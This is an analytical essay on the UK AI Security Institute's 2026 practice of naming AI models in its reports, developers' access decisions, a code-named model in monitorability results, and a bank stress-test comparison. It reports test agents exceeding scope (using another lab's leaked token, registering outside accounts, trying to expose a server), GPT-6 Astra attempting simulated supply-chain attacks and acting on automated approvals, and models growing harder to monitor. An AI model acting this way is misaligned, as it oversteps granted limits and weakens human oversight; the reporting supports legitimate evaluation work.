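OpenAI (2026) wrote in its reply on 4 August that the institute had told it about the findings the day before. If that was the first it had heard of them, OpenAI had very little time to object to the report or rewrite it. This is some of the best public evidence on how much say a developer has over publication, although a security incident may follow different rules from a planned study.

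OpenAI did not dispute the findings and thanked the institute for its work. It also gave a fuller account of its model's actions. GPT-5.6 Sol had picked up an access token that another company's agent had left in public, and had registered accounts with outside internet services. It had then tried and failed to make a server inside the test reachable from the internet. OpenAI called the other company only "another lab", but readers of the institute's report knew it was Anthropic.

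In its reply, OpenAI also promised to review how it handles outside testing, including requests to turn on internet access or lower a model's safeguards. The review could make tests safer, but it could also leave testers with less access.

The institute said it was investigating further with both companies, and on 23 October it published a follow-up on why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Anthropic had already disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during the company's own hacking tests, so outsiders could compare its account of its models with the institute's. Willison, who writes a blog about software and AI, reproduced a passage from the technical report in which the institute admitted it was uncertain how far Mythos 5 had recognised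 that the people were real.

### GPT-6 Astra

After the incident, the institute built a test for the same kind of behaviour. It gave a model a difficult hacking challenge in a setting where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet and the model's tools, so nothing the model did could reach a real system. The institute watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on.

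The institute tried this on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release on 3 September. OpenAI published the first results that day, in a section on the institute's findings in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model. Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 simulated attempts, or 12%, when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits. With clearer instructions, the number fell to 2 in 500. Astra often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after only an automated reply, even when it had recognised the reply as automated.

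OpenAI published this under its own name. In the same document, it described Astra as "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. But its account of the institute's test gave figures only for Astra, so readers could not check that comparison against the only test in which an outside body had looked for supply-chain attacks.

The institute published the missing comparison on 28 September, and the newer model, Astra, had the worst result. According to Help Net Security, GPT-5.5 never completed a supply-chain attack in the simulation, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its attempts and Astra in 29.2%.

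OpenAI also had evidence for its claim. It had replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both models and looked for serious misconduct, such as deleting data without asking. Its monitor flagged Astra 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. These were ordinary office tasks, whereas the institute had set up a hard challenge that tempted the model to cheat. A model can behave better than its predecessor in everyday work and worse under pressure, and customers may care about either. OpenAI's figures cannot support the broader impression that Astra was better at keeping within limits in general.

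A model has to be both willing and able to complete an attack, so GPT-5.5 may have scored zero partly because it was less capable. Astra frequently considered that it might be in a simulation, and it might act differently if it believed the targets were real. The institute's figure of 29.2% is well above the 12% in OpenAI's document. The institute had told OpenAI that it was doing follow-up experiments, and the later figure may come from a revised test, so the two should not be treated as repeat measurements of the same thing.

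In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding set OpenAI's launch claims beside the independent findings and called the company's comparison between generations "unintentionally comical". Her article appeared on the site of Socket, which sells software security and so had a commercial interest in the subject. Readers could still check the contradiction she pointed to, because the claims and the findings were about the same named model.

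The institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research without being prompted, which was a good result for OpenAI. Other results were more worrying. When neither model wrote out its reasoning, Astra could solve far harder maths problems than its predecessor. It was also much better at controlling the content of its written reasoning. Both abilities could help a model evade supervision, although the institute did not directly test whether Astra would do so. OpenAI published all of these findings.

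OpenAI and the institute were still working together that autumn. On 1 December the institute published results for GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on "Zero Energy", a simulated company network with proper defences and no planted weaknesses. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Because of a set-up mistake, the models started further inside the network than the institute intended. The five-hour solution that made the news was unusually fast. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours.

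GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for two weeks. OpenAI responded that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public one had stricter safeguards against risky hacking requests, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The reply was useful to customers because the institute had tested the model with its safeguards switched off. If the institute had not named the model, no company would have had a reason to reply.

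### Which developers are named

The table lists these reports and the models they are mainly about, leaving out models that appear only for comparison.

| Date | Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Tests before release | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | — |
| December 2024 | Tests before release | — | o1 |
| November 2025 | Alignment | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 | — |
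| April 2026 | Hacking | Mythos Preview | — |
| Around 1 May 2026 | Hacking | — | GPT-5.5 |
| May 2026 | Trend in hacking | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
| July 2026 | Cheating | Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| August 2026 | Incident | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| September 2026 | Supply-chain attacks | — | GPT-6 Astra |
| October 2026 | Causes of the incident | Mythos 5 | — |
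| December 2026 | Hacking | — | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra |

Anthropic and OpenAI each appear in seven of the 11, and no other developer appears, including Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft. The institute has named other developers' models elsewhere, including xAI's Grok-3 in the persuasion paper and three Chinese models in its posts of July 2026. But up to late October 2026, no title or summary in its blog index mentions a Google model, although Google had given the institute early access to Gemini 3.

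The two companies that appear are also the two that the institute had thanked in 2025 for in-depth access. OpenAI describes itself as one of the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with the British and American institutes. The August incident shows how cooperation can lead to bad publicity. The institute could run that test only because Anthropic and OpenAI had let it switch off their filters. A company that had refused would not have had a model in the test and would have avoided the publicity.

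Cooperation doesn't explain the whole pattern. Google cooperated but is absent, and the institute could test the Chinese open models without their developers' help. Another explanation is that the institute writes about whichever models set records or attract attention, and in 2026 many of those came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Mythos Preview, for example, was already famous when the institute reported on it. The two explanations are hard to separate because the companies with the most striking models also gave the institute the most to work with.

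If only companies that open their systems can have their models' misbehaviour reported by name, a company can protect its reputation by keeping its systems closed. The institute could reduce this advantage by testing every major product as an ordinary customer, but it could not get the deeper results that way, including most of those on Mythos 5 and Astra.

The institute has not publicly explained why it named models more often in 2026. Its April, July and August posts give no reason, and no title in its blog index up to late October announces a policy on names. It may have judged that some findings were too serious to publish without naming the model. An incident involving real people would have been especially hard to report without the model's name, because the institute had to notify GitHub, which hosted the software project, and other people the agents had contacted.

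These reports weaken the claim that developers cooperate only if the institute leaves their models unnamed. The cheating study in July and the incident report in August both named OpenAI's model, and in September OpenAI itself published the institute's unfavourable findings on GPT-6.2 Astra. Some developers withheld newer models that month, but the institute had access to Astra before its release in November.

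## Access withheld in September 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access to it. Four weeks earlier AISI had published its incident report, which was most damaging to the previous model, Mythos 5. The timing is consistent with the view that naming models makes developers less willing to cooperate with AISI. But the US government was also restricting foreign access to Anthropic's models that summer, and had started before the incident.

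### How access stopped and resumed

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 together with Fable 5.1. They are the same model with different safeguards, according to Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Anyone can buy access to Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has approved, all of which were American at the launch. tbreak, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic was working with the US government to add others in the US and abroad. The institute could therefore try Fable 5.1 as a customer, but not Mythos 5.1, from which it could learn more about the model's hacking ability.

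Anthropic had never before excluded the institute from its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Financial Times broke the story, which Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* recounts in Russian. A British government source told the Financial Times that national security officials feared this was the start of a trend in which the institute no longer received the newest models. Some officials suspected that Anthropic had acted at the US administration's request, but nobody had confirmed this. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described a related British fear that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

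De Zoete, the institute's director, discussed this in his letter that month to Byrne, the chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. According to ITPro, he wrote that Anthropic had "made clear" at the release that no organisation outside the US had Mythos 5.1. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic could have told the institute who was excluded without saying why.

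On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Its sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on computer security. The US official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

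It is not clear which models the request covered. ITPro connected it with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but Anthropic and OpenAI had launched those models two days before Politico's article. The Indian Express pointed out that ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything besides Mythos 5.1.

On 12 October Narayan, the AI minister, announced that the institute was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes his speech, in which he said the government had spent weeks in talks with the US government and the developers "to retain access" to models before release. The talks took place at the United Nations and at a meeting of AI companies that the King hosted in Scotland.

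The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position after Narayan lobbied it, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. By using the word "retain", Narayan avoided admitting that there had been anything to reverse.

### American restrictions began first

The refusal of access to Mythos 5.1 came after the institute's two unfavourable reports on named models that summer, so the reports could have caused it. But the American policy that might explain the refusal is older than both reports.

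On 12 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* cites national security and a dispute over a possible jailbreak as the reasons. Anthropic suspended the models for all customers because complying any other way was hard. The Next Web reported that Britain asked for an exemption and the US refused. The restrictions were temporary, and by late July the institute was running Mythos 5 in the test that led to the incident.

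Later in June, the White House office that would make the September request asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. By mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026). On 4 August, the day the institute published its incident report, the administration met technology leaders to finalise a pre-release security review of "closed" models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026).

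The table sets these events beside the institute's reports on named models.

| Date in 2026 | Access to models | Reports on named models |
|---|---|---|
| April | The institute tests Mythos Preview | Hacking ability of Mythos Preview |
| 12 June | US bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | — |
| Late June | US asks OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 | — |
| July | US decides which companies can use new models | Cheating by OpenAI and Anthropic models |
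| 4 August | White House meeting on reviews before release | Incident involving Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 1 September | Anthropic limits Mythos 5.1 to US organisations | — |
| By 3 September | The institute tests GPT-6 Astra before its release | — |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House request | — |
| 28 September | — | Supply-chain attacks by GPT-6 Astra |
| 12 October | Minister says tests of the latest models are under way | — |
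| 23 October | — | Follow-up on Mythos 5 |

The American restrictions alone could have led Anthropic to refuse access. The order of events doesn't rule out resentment as a second reason, since the testers had just embarrassed the company and the restrictions would have given it a convenient excuse not to deal with them.

The refusal adds little to the case against naming, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose American policy alone made it 80% likely that Anthropic would withhold Mythos 5.1, and that anger about the incident report would have raised this to 90%. Someone who had thought it 50% likely that Anthropic was angry should then raise that estimate to only about 53% after the refusal (0.9 divided by the sum of 0.9 and 0.8). Without American restrictions, the refusal would have been far more surprising, and therefore much stronger evidence of anger.

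### Other developers and other testers

Reluctance to be named should affect developers that the institute has named, and testers that have done the naming. Neither pattern is clear.

Both of that summer's unfavourable reports had also named OpenAI models, yet OpenAI still let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release. OpenAI had less to resent than Anthropic, because its model had behaved much better in the incident, so its cooperation doesn't prove that Anthropic felt the same way. The later results on Astra were worse for OpenAI, but it still gave the institute a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

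Astra is also hard to reconcile with the American explanation. If the US reviewed "every new frontier model" before Britain could see it, the institute should have received Astra only after such a review. The Americans may have finished reviewing it in time, or the policy may have been less consistent than the official claimed. The date of the White House request reported by Politico is also unclear. Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, whereas LBC stated that the request had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1.

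Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the US, most of which had never published anything about its models. If it had wanted to punish the institute, it could have given other foreign partners access. Anthropic might have sought an exception for the institute if relations had been better, but Britain had failed to get one from the US in June, before the incident, so better relations might not have helped.

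European regulators had already missed out on an earlier model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview. When Anthropic announced it in April, Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's had begun talks with Anthropic about the model, and that agency had not been able to test it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense* reported in May that Anthropic had denied EU regulators access. The British institute tested the model and published results that identified it by name.

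The UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) told business leaders that the institute had found Mythos substantially more capable of attacking computer systems than other models. The institute continued to receive access afterwards. In June, a minister told the House of Lords, in an exchange that Westminster Brief reproduced, that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Fable before its release. This is useful evidence about how naming a model affects access, but weaker evidence about how criticising one does, since the April report described an impressive model and not a misbehaving one. EU regulators also have legal powers that the institute lacks, which may have made Anthropic more cautious with them.

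### The reason for the refusal

Neither Anthropic nor the British government publicly linked the refusal to the institute's reports. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and its launch announcement mentioned only its work with the US government to expand access. The Turkish newspaper Dünya's article *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı* noted that the refusal came soon after the incident but did not claim that the incident had caused it.

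The institute had admitted mistakes in how it ran the test, so the incident might have mattered for a reason unrelated to names. According to Dünya, Anthropic emphasised that the testers had removed the model's safety restrictions and deliberately given it internet access. A company might hesitate to give the same testers a more capable model even if they had promised never to publish its name. In any case, the institute's pause after the incident would have kept it from running its riskiest cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 in September.

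The way access returned also suggests that governments were the main obstacle. Narayan credited talks with Washington and the companies, and nobody reported that the institute had agreed to stop naming models. The institute published its unfavourable results on Astra during those talks, and regained access to Mythos 5 in late October. It could have privately agreed to be more discreet in future, but there is no public sign that it did.

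However, the headlines implied more about Anthropic than Narayan announced on 12 October. The only model he named belongs to Google, which had no model in any of the institute's unfavourable reports that summer. Google had said it would restrict Gemini to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*, so the institute had obtained a model that ordinary customers could not buy. Narayan did not say whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1. If it had not, Anthropic, the developer with the worst named result, was still withholding that model.

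Naming its models may have had a small effect on Anthropic's decision, but the timing fits better with an American policy that would have excluded the institute whatever it had published. The timing doesn't support the claim that developers in general withdraw when the institute names their models.

### Caution without a threat

A body with no power to demand access to models has to consider how a developer might react before it publishes, even if that developer has never complained and no company has retaliated. It may rationally leave a model unnamed because of a small risk of losing valuable access.

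If, for example, the institute values early access to a developer's next model at 100 points and the public benefit of naming a model in a routine report at 5 points, it should leave the name out if it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that naming the model will lose it that access. Few officials could confidently put the risk below 5%. If the finding is serious and the benefit of naming the model is 50 points, the institute should name it unless the risk is above 50%. This reasoning would fit the institute's habit of leaving models unnamed in general studies while naming Mythos 5 after agents had acted against real people, though the need to notify those affected could explain the naming of Mythos 5 equally well.

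This also makes the institute's record hard to interpret. Suppose it prepares ten reports that name a model, expects trouble over three of them, and publishes only the other seven. If no developer objects or retaliates, outsiders may conclude that naming models is safe, without seeing the three reports that could have tested this conclusion. The reports that named models in 2026 therefore show that developers tolerated those reports, including some harsh ones, but not that they would tolerate any report.

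The calculation assumes that a developer can leave without losing much, which may not be true. The institute offers expert testing that a company would otherwise have to do or buy. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times reporter watched four of the institute's experts use a custom algorithm to try to make a chatbot give instructions for making anthrax. A company that refused such help might miss a weakness that criminals would later find. Refusal also attracts attention, as it did for Anthropic in September. A developer that withholds a model may later grant access to it, so the institute may be more cautious than it needs to be if it treats every refusal as permanent.

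Since the summer, the institute has also had to consider how the US government might react to its reports. According to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of Politico's article, the September request left companies to choose between withholding models from the institute and risking displeasing the White House. A developer may now be willing to share a model but unable to. If American officials dislike a British report that embarrasses an American company, the institute may lose access even if the company accepts being named. No evidence has emerged that this has happened.

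De Zoete came closest to making the cooperation argument in his letter. He credited the institute's "trusted relationships" with enabling it to test models that represent major advances across the industry, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. He did not say what that trust depends on. It could depend partly on discretion about names, but it could equally depend on keeping models secure, testing them competently and giving developers useful advice. Asked in October how long the restored access would last, Narayan said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when it relied on other people's technology, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. His answer was about access rather than publication, and no minister, institute official or developer appears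 to have said publicly that naming models puts access at risk.

Critics have focused on the lack of legal power. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, praised how fast the institute had reported on Mythos Preview but argued that the British response had no enforcement power. He wanted to combine the institute's expertise with the EU's regulatory powers. The Decoder reported that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, had told Politico he found it deeply concerning that companies, not regulators, were deciding how to handle such risks. The problem also affects testers outside government. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, wrote that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time, which can make their results less reliable.

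A legal right to test models would remove much of the reason for caution, because a developer that disliked a report could not respond by withholding its next model. It would help less if the US government banned sharing, since a company cannot easily obey two governments with conflicting orders. At the end of November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks. But 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes him as asking AI companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with testing, so developers could still refuse.

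## A code name among named models, December 2026

By December 2026 the institute was again testing Anthropic's models before release. On 2 December it published results for a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, and for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But it referred to the newest model it had tested by a code name, DERWENT, and did not disclose who made it, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

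The results concern monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), which came out the same day, defines this as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The institute found that recent models were generally harder to monitor than older ones, and on one measure DERWENT was harder to monitor than earlier models but easier than Claude Mythos 5.2.

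### Why one model has a code name

The article in 凤凰网 gives no reason for the code name and doesn't mention whether DERWENT was on sale or whether the institute had promised to name it later. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the blog post that introduced the results, attributes them to "pre-deployment testing". That fits an unreleased model, but a model's being unreleased can't fully explain the code name, because the institute also tested Mythos 5.2 before release and named it.

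A more likely explanation is that DERWENT's developer had not yet announced the model. Other cases from that autumn fit this. Google had already announced Gemini 4 Argon when the AI minister named it in October, and GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale by the time the institute published its hacking results. The institute may therefore name a model once its developer has made it public, regardless of when it was tested. It has not announced such a rule, so this is an inference from a few cases.

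Derwent is the name of several English rivers, so the word doesn't reveal which model it refers to. Institute staff already use a code name for each pre-deployment exercise, and Derwent may be one of these. If so, reusing it in public was slightly risky, because anyone who had seen it in an email or a calendar would know which model it meant. A new name chosen only for publication would avoid that risk.

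### A better label than a colour

Readers of the May 2024 post could compare Purple with Green but not with any product they knew. DERWENT appears beside named models, so anyone who knows how Claude Mythos 5.2 did can tell roughly where DERWENT stands on the same measure.

Readers can compare the institute's findings on the named models with what their developers have said. 凤凰网 reported that Google DeepMind had acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than earlier versions, and that OpenAI had reported a marked decline for GPT-6 Astra. Readers can't make this comparison for DERWENT, even if its developer has already published something relevant about its models in general.

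An unusual code word is also easier to track across publications than a colour or a letter. The institute has used "Model A" for different models in different publications, and searching the web for "Model A" doesn't help. If the institute used DERWENT again for the same model, readers could find both results and have a record of the model's performance before they knew its name.

The main difference between the colours and the code name is how long there is a reason to keep them. The need to protect an unreleased product could explain DERWENT until the developer announces the model, but it couldn't explain the colours at all.

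### What early publication gains

The institute could also have protected the unreleased product by leaving DERWENT out, but that might have suggested that each new model was harder to monitor than the last. DERWENT, the newest model, was easier to monitor than Mythos 5.2 on the measure that 凤凰网 reported. The code name let the institute include this result, which made the trend look less steep.

The institute could also have held back the whole report until DERWENT's launch, but that would have delayed the findings on Astra, Mythos 5.2 and Argon by weeks or months because one model was not yet on sale. According to TRT Haber, King Charles had called an AI safety summit at Buckingham Palace for that Friday. Because the report came out on the Wednesday, the people attending could discuss its results.

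Organisations can do much of what an early warning calls for without knowing which model it concerns. After the hacking results of 1 December, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to assume that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was out of date, and to repair weaknesses in their software within hours instead of days, as Help Net Security reported. The institute had named the models in those results, but the advice would have been just as useful if it had used the code name DERWENT for all of them. Similarly, a company that relies on monitoring can review its arrangements after reading that new models are harder to monitor, whoever makes them.

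### Guessing by elimination

Readers may try to identify the one code-named model by ruling out the developers of the three named models, but this is unreliable because a developer can have a second model in testing. By the start of December, the institute had already tested successors to models that OpenAI and Anthropic had released in September. The release dates in the trends report are a more reliable way to re-identify the models in that report.

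How much a reader can learn by elimination depends on how likely a named developer is to have another model awaiting release. In a hypothetical case, any of five developers might have made the hidden model, and the report names models from three of them.

| What the reader assumes about the three named developers | Chance for each named developer | Chance for each of the other two |
|---|---|---|
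| None has a second model in testing | 0% | 50% |
| Each is half as likely as the others to have made the hidden model | 14% | 29% |
| Each is as likely as the others | 20% | 20% |

The first assumption leaves the reader with two candidates, while under the last, the names in the report provide no information. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but an outsider has little basis for saying where.

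A wrong guess can hurt a company that had nothing to do with the result. Suppose readers decide that the hidden model belongs to Developer S, when Developer T made it. S can deny this only by disclosing something about what it has or hasn't given the institute, which it may want to keep private. Its denial also makes T easier to identify. If three of the five developers truthfully deny that the model is theirs, a reader who guesses between the other two has a one in two chance of being right, without having learned anything from the institute.

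If a developer releases a major model soon after a report that uses a code name, people will assume that it is the coded model, and they may be right. If the developer publishes the institute's figures at launch, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, it might confirm the link by accident, because readers could match them with the coded model's figures. But a developer that wants to avoid the connection can leave the figures out, so matching is least likely to work when the result is bad.

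No one seems to have publicly identified DERWENT in the first days after the report. Guesses about its developer could be based only on the kind of elimination described here.

### What changes on release day

Hiding a model's name does the public little harm before the model goes on sale, because only the developer and its partners are using it and no customer has to decide whether to trust it. Once the model is released, hiding the name does much more harm, and the main reason for secrecy no longer applies.

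The people who most need the result are those planning to give a model access to something important. In its primer, the institute mentions agents in critical national infrastructure, financial services and AI safety research, and says that an agent with more access could do more harm. A bank, for example, might want an agent to handle payments while another program monitors it for mistakes. If the bank searches the institute's work for DERWENT's commercial name once the model is on sale, it will find nothing. It may well conclude that the institute never tested the model, even though the result has been public since 2 December.

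Other researchers have a similar problem. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper about placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, uses findings by OpenAI and the institute on Astra to support a proposal for what evaluators could test. Its readers can look up Astra but not DERWENT, because DERWENT is a code name.

The code name also delays any effect on the developer's reputation. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five things developers could disclose about how well others can monitor their models, and argues that disclosure can give companies a reason to keep their models monitorable. At least one leading developer had already disclosed each of the five. A developer that appears only as DERWENT gets neither credit nor blame. 凤凰网's summary of the results mentioned Mythos 5.2 but not DERWENT, which got a single sentence further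 down. Readers therefore heard about Anthropic, though Mythos 5.2 had the more striking result and might have led the story anyway.

A short delay could even help if everyone knows when it will end, because it creates a deadline that a code name with no end date doesn't. A developer that expects the result to appear beside its product's name at launch has some weeks to improve the model or its monitoring, and can ask the institute to test the model again. The public would then see both results.

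### How to make a code name temporary

The simplest way to make a code name temporary is to print the condition for replacing it alongside, such as "We will name this model when its developer announces it." Readers would then know when to check for the real name, and could complain if the institute didn't publish it.

The condition needs some care, because developers don't always release a model to everyone on one day. If the institute waited for general sale to name a model, one restricted to approved customers, as Mythos 5.1 was, might stay anonymous for as long as it was in use. A cancelled launch would cause the same problem, because the name would never be revealed. The table shows one set of rules that would cover these cases.

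| What the developer does | What the institute does |
|---|---|
| Announces the model before anyone can use it | Names it on the day of the announcement |
| Gives it quietly to a few customers first | Names it when the first customer gets it |
| Announces it and puts it on sale the same day | Names it that day |
| Has not released it six months after the report | States that it is still unreleased and sets a new date |

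The six months for DERWENT would end on 2 June 2027. The last rule does not require the institute to name a model that its developer has dropped. The developer may have cancelled the launch because the tests went badly, as one would want, and customers only need to know that they can stop looking for the product.

The institute and the developer would do best to agree on the condition before the tests begin, when neither knows how the model will perform. Otherwise a developer might agree to be named only if the result was good. Suppose the institute publishes ten results under code names, five good and five bad, and the developers later agree to be named for all five good results and one bad one. Five of the six named results would then be good, compared with half of all ten. Readers who saw only the named results would think better of the industry than they should.

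Some developers might refuse early access on these terms, though it is hard to know how many. The terms would not differ much from how the institute treated GPT-6.2 Astra, which it tested before release and named afterwards. A developer that accepts this treatment has little more to fear from a code name that expires at launch, although it might object to a bad result appearing on launch day. A short, fixed delay would meet that objection better than an open-ended one.

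Naming the model in a new report would not be enough, because readers would still have to discover that the earlier result belonged to it. The December report needs a note giving the product's name for readers who start there. The institute's later reports on the model should also link back to it, because someone who starts from the product will probably never search for DERWENT. The developer could add the same link to the model's system card, which *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* already recommends as a place for this kind of information.

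The link should also state how the tested version differs from the one on sale. The summary of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns, for example, that the results do not reflect how the models would perform with their safeguards on. According to TRT Haber, OpenAI said customers had to pass extra security checks to get wider access to the public version. A note that said only "DERWENT is now on sale" could lead readers to apply the December result to a product that might have changed since.

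One tested model can also become two products, as with Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. If DERWENT's developer did the same, the institute would have to link the result to both names and say which version it had tested.

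## Bank stress tests, where regulators tried both aggregates and names

Long before anyone tested AI models, bank supervisors had to decide whether to publish results for named banks or only totals, and economists have measured some of the effects. A bank stress test estimates whether a bank would survive a severe downturn. Supervisors assume, for example, that unemployment rises and house prices fall, estimate the bank's losses, and check whether it would have enough capital left. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses, mainly its shareholders' money.

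American and European supervisors published three such tests in little over a year.

| Test | Banks tested | What supervisors published | Banks that fell short | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, May 2009 | 19 | Results for each bank | 10 | $75 billion |
| Europe, October 2009 | 22 | Aggregates only | None below 6% capital | None reported |
| Europe, July 2010 | 91 | Results for each bank | 7 | €3.5 billion |

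### The American test of 2009

The US test covered the 19 largest banking groups, which held about two-thirds of the country's bank assets. It took place during a financial panic, when investors could not tell which banks were sound. The Federal Reserve (2009) and two other agencies released the results on 7 May. The ten banks that fell short needed between $0.6 billion and $33.9 billion each in extra capital, or $75 billion in total. This was a relief because analysts had expected a total of $100–200 billion.

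Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, examined how investors reacted. They estimated how each bank's shares normally moved with an index of financial companies, and treated any movement beyond that as a response to news. When the results came out, shares in banks that had fallen short rose, while shares in sound banks showed no clear reaction.

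The researchers suspected that investors welcomed shortfalls because they had expected larger ones, and tested this with an earlier event. In February the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Ben Bernanke, had indicated that the government would not use the results to nationalise banks. This mattered most to the banks that investors thought were weak, so the researchers used each bank's share-price jump that week as a rough measure of the shortfall investors expected. After allowing for that, they found that banks with larger shortfalls did worse in May. Investors had already worked out which banks were short of capital, but they learned from the test how large the shortfalls were.

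Morgan (2011), in *Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity*, argued that the test had helped to end the panic by supplying this information. However, publishing results for named banks was only part of the intervention. In February, before supervisors had published any results, the cost of insuring the weak banks' debts had already fallen by 0.29 to 0.45 percentage points relative to the sound banks' debts. It fell by another 0.59 points around the time the results were published. The government had also promised capital to any bank that could not raise it privately, so when investors learned of a shortfall, they knew it would be filled. By November the ten banks had added more than $77 billion of common equity, the Dallas Fed (2009) reported.

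### Europe publishes totals, then names

The results of the first European test came out on 1 October 2009. The Committee of European Banking Supervisors, CEBS (2009), wrote that the test was meant to give policymakers "aggregate information" and not to assess how much capital individual banks needed. In a severe downturn, the 22 banks tested would lose almost €400 billion over two years. Their combined Tier 1 ratio, which compares a bank's strongest capital with its assets weighted by risk, would stay above 8%, and no bank would fall below 6%, compared with a legal minimum of 4%.

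The finding that no bank would fall below 6% applied to every bank tested, much like AISI's finding that it could jailbreak every system. But CEBS did not name the 22 banks, and an investor could not tell a bank that would end up at 6.1% from one at 12%.

Researchers had the same difficulty. *Capital Market Consequences of EU Bank Stress Tests* (Ellahie, 2012) left out the 2009 test because Ellahie could not tell which banks were in it. Researchers need to know which banks were tested to measure the effect on their share prices, so the evidence on naming comes mostly from tests that named banks. Researchers also cannot simply compare Europe's October results with America's May results, because the panic had eased by October and the two governments had made different promises.

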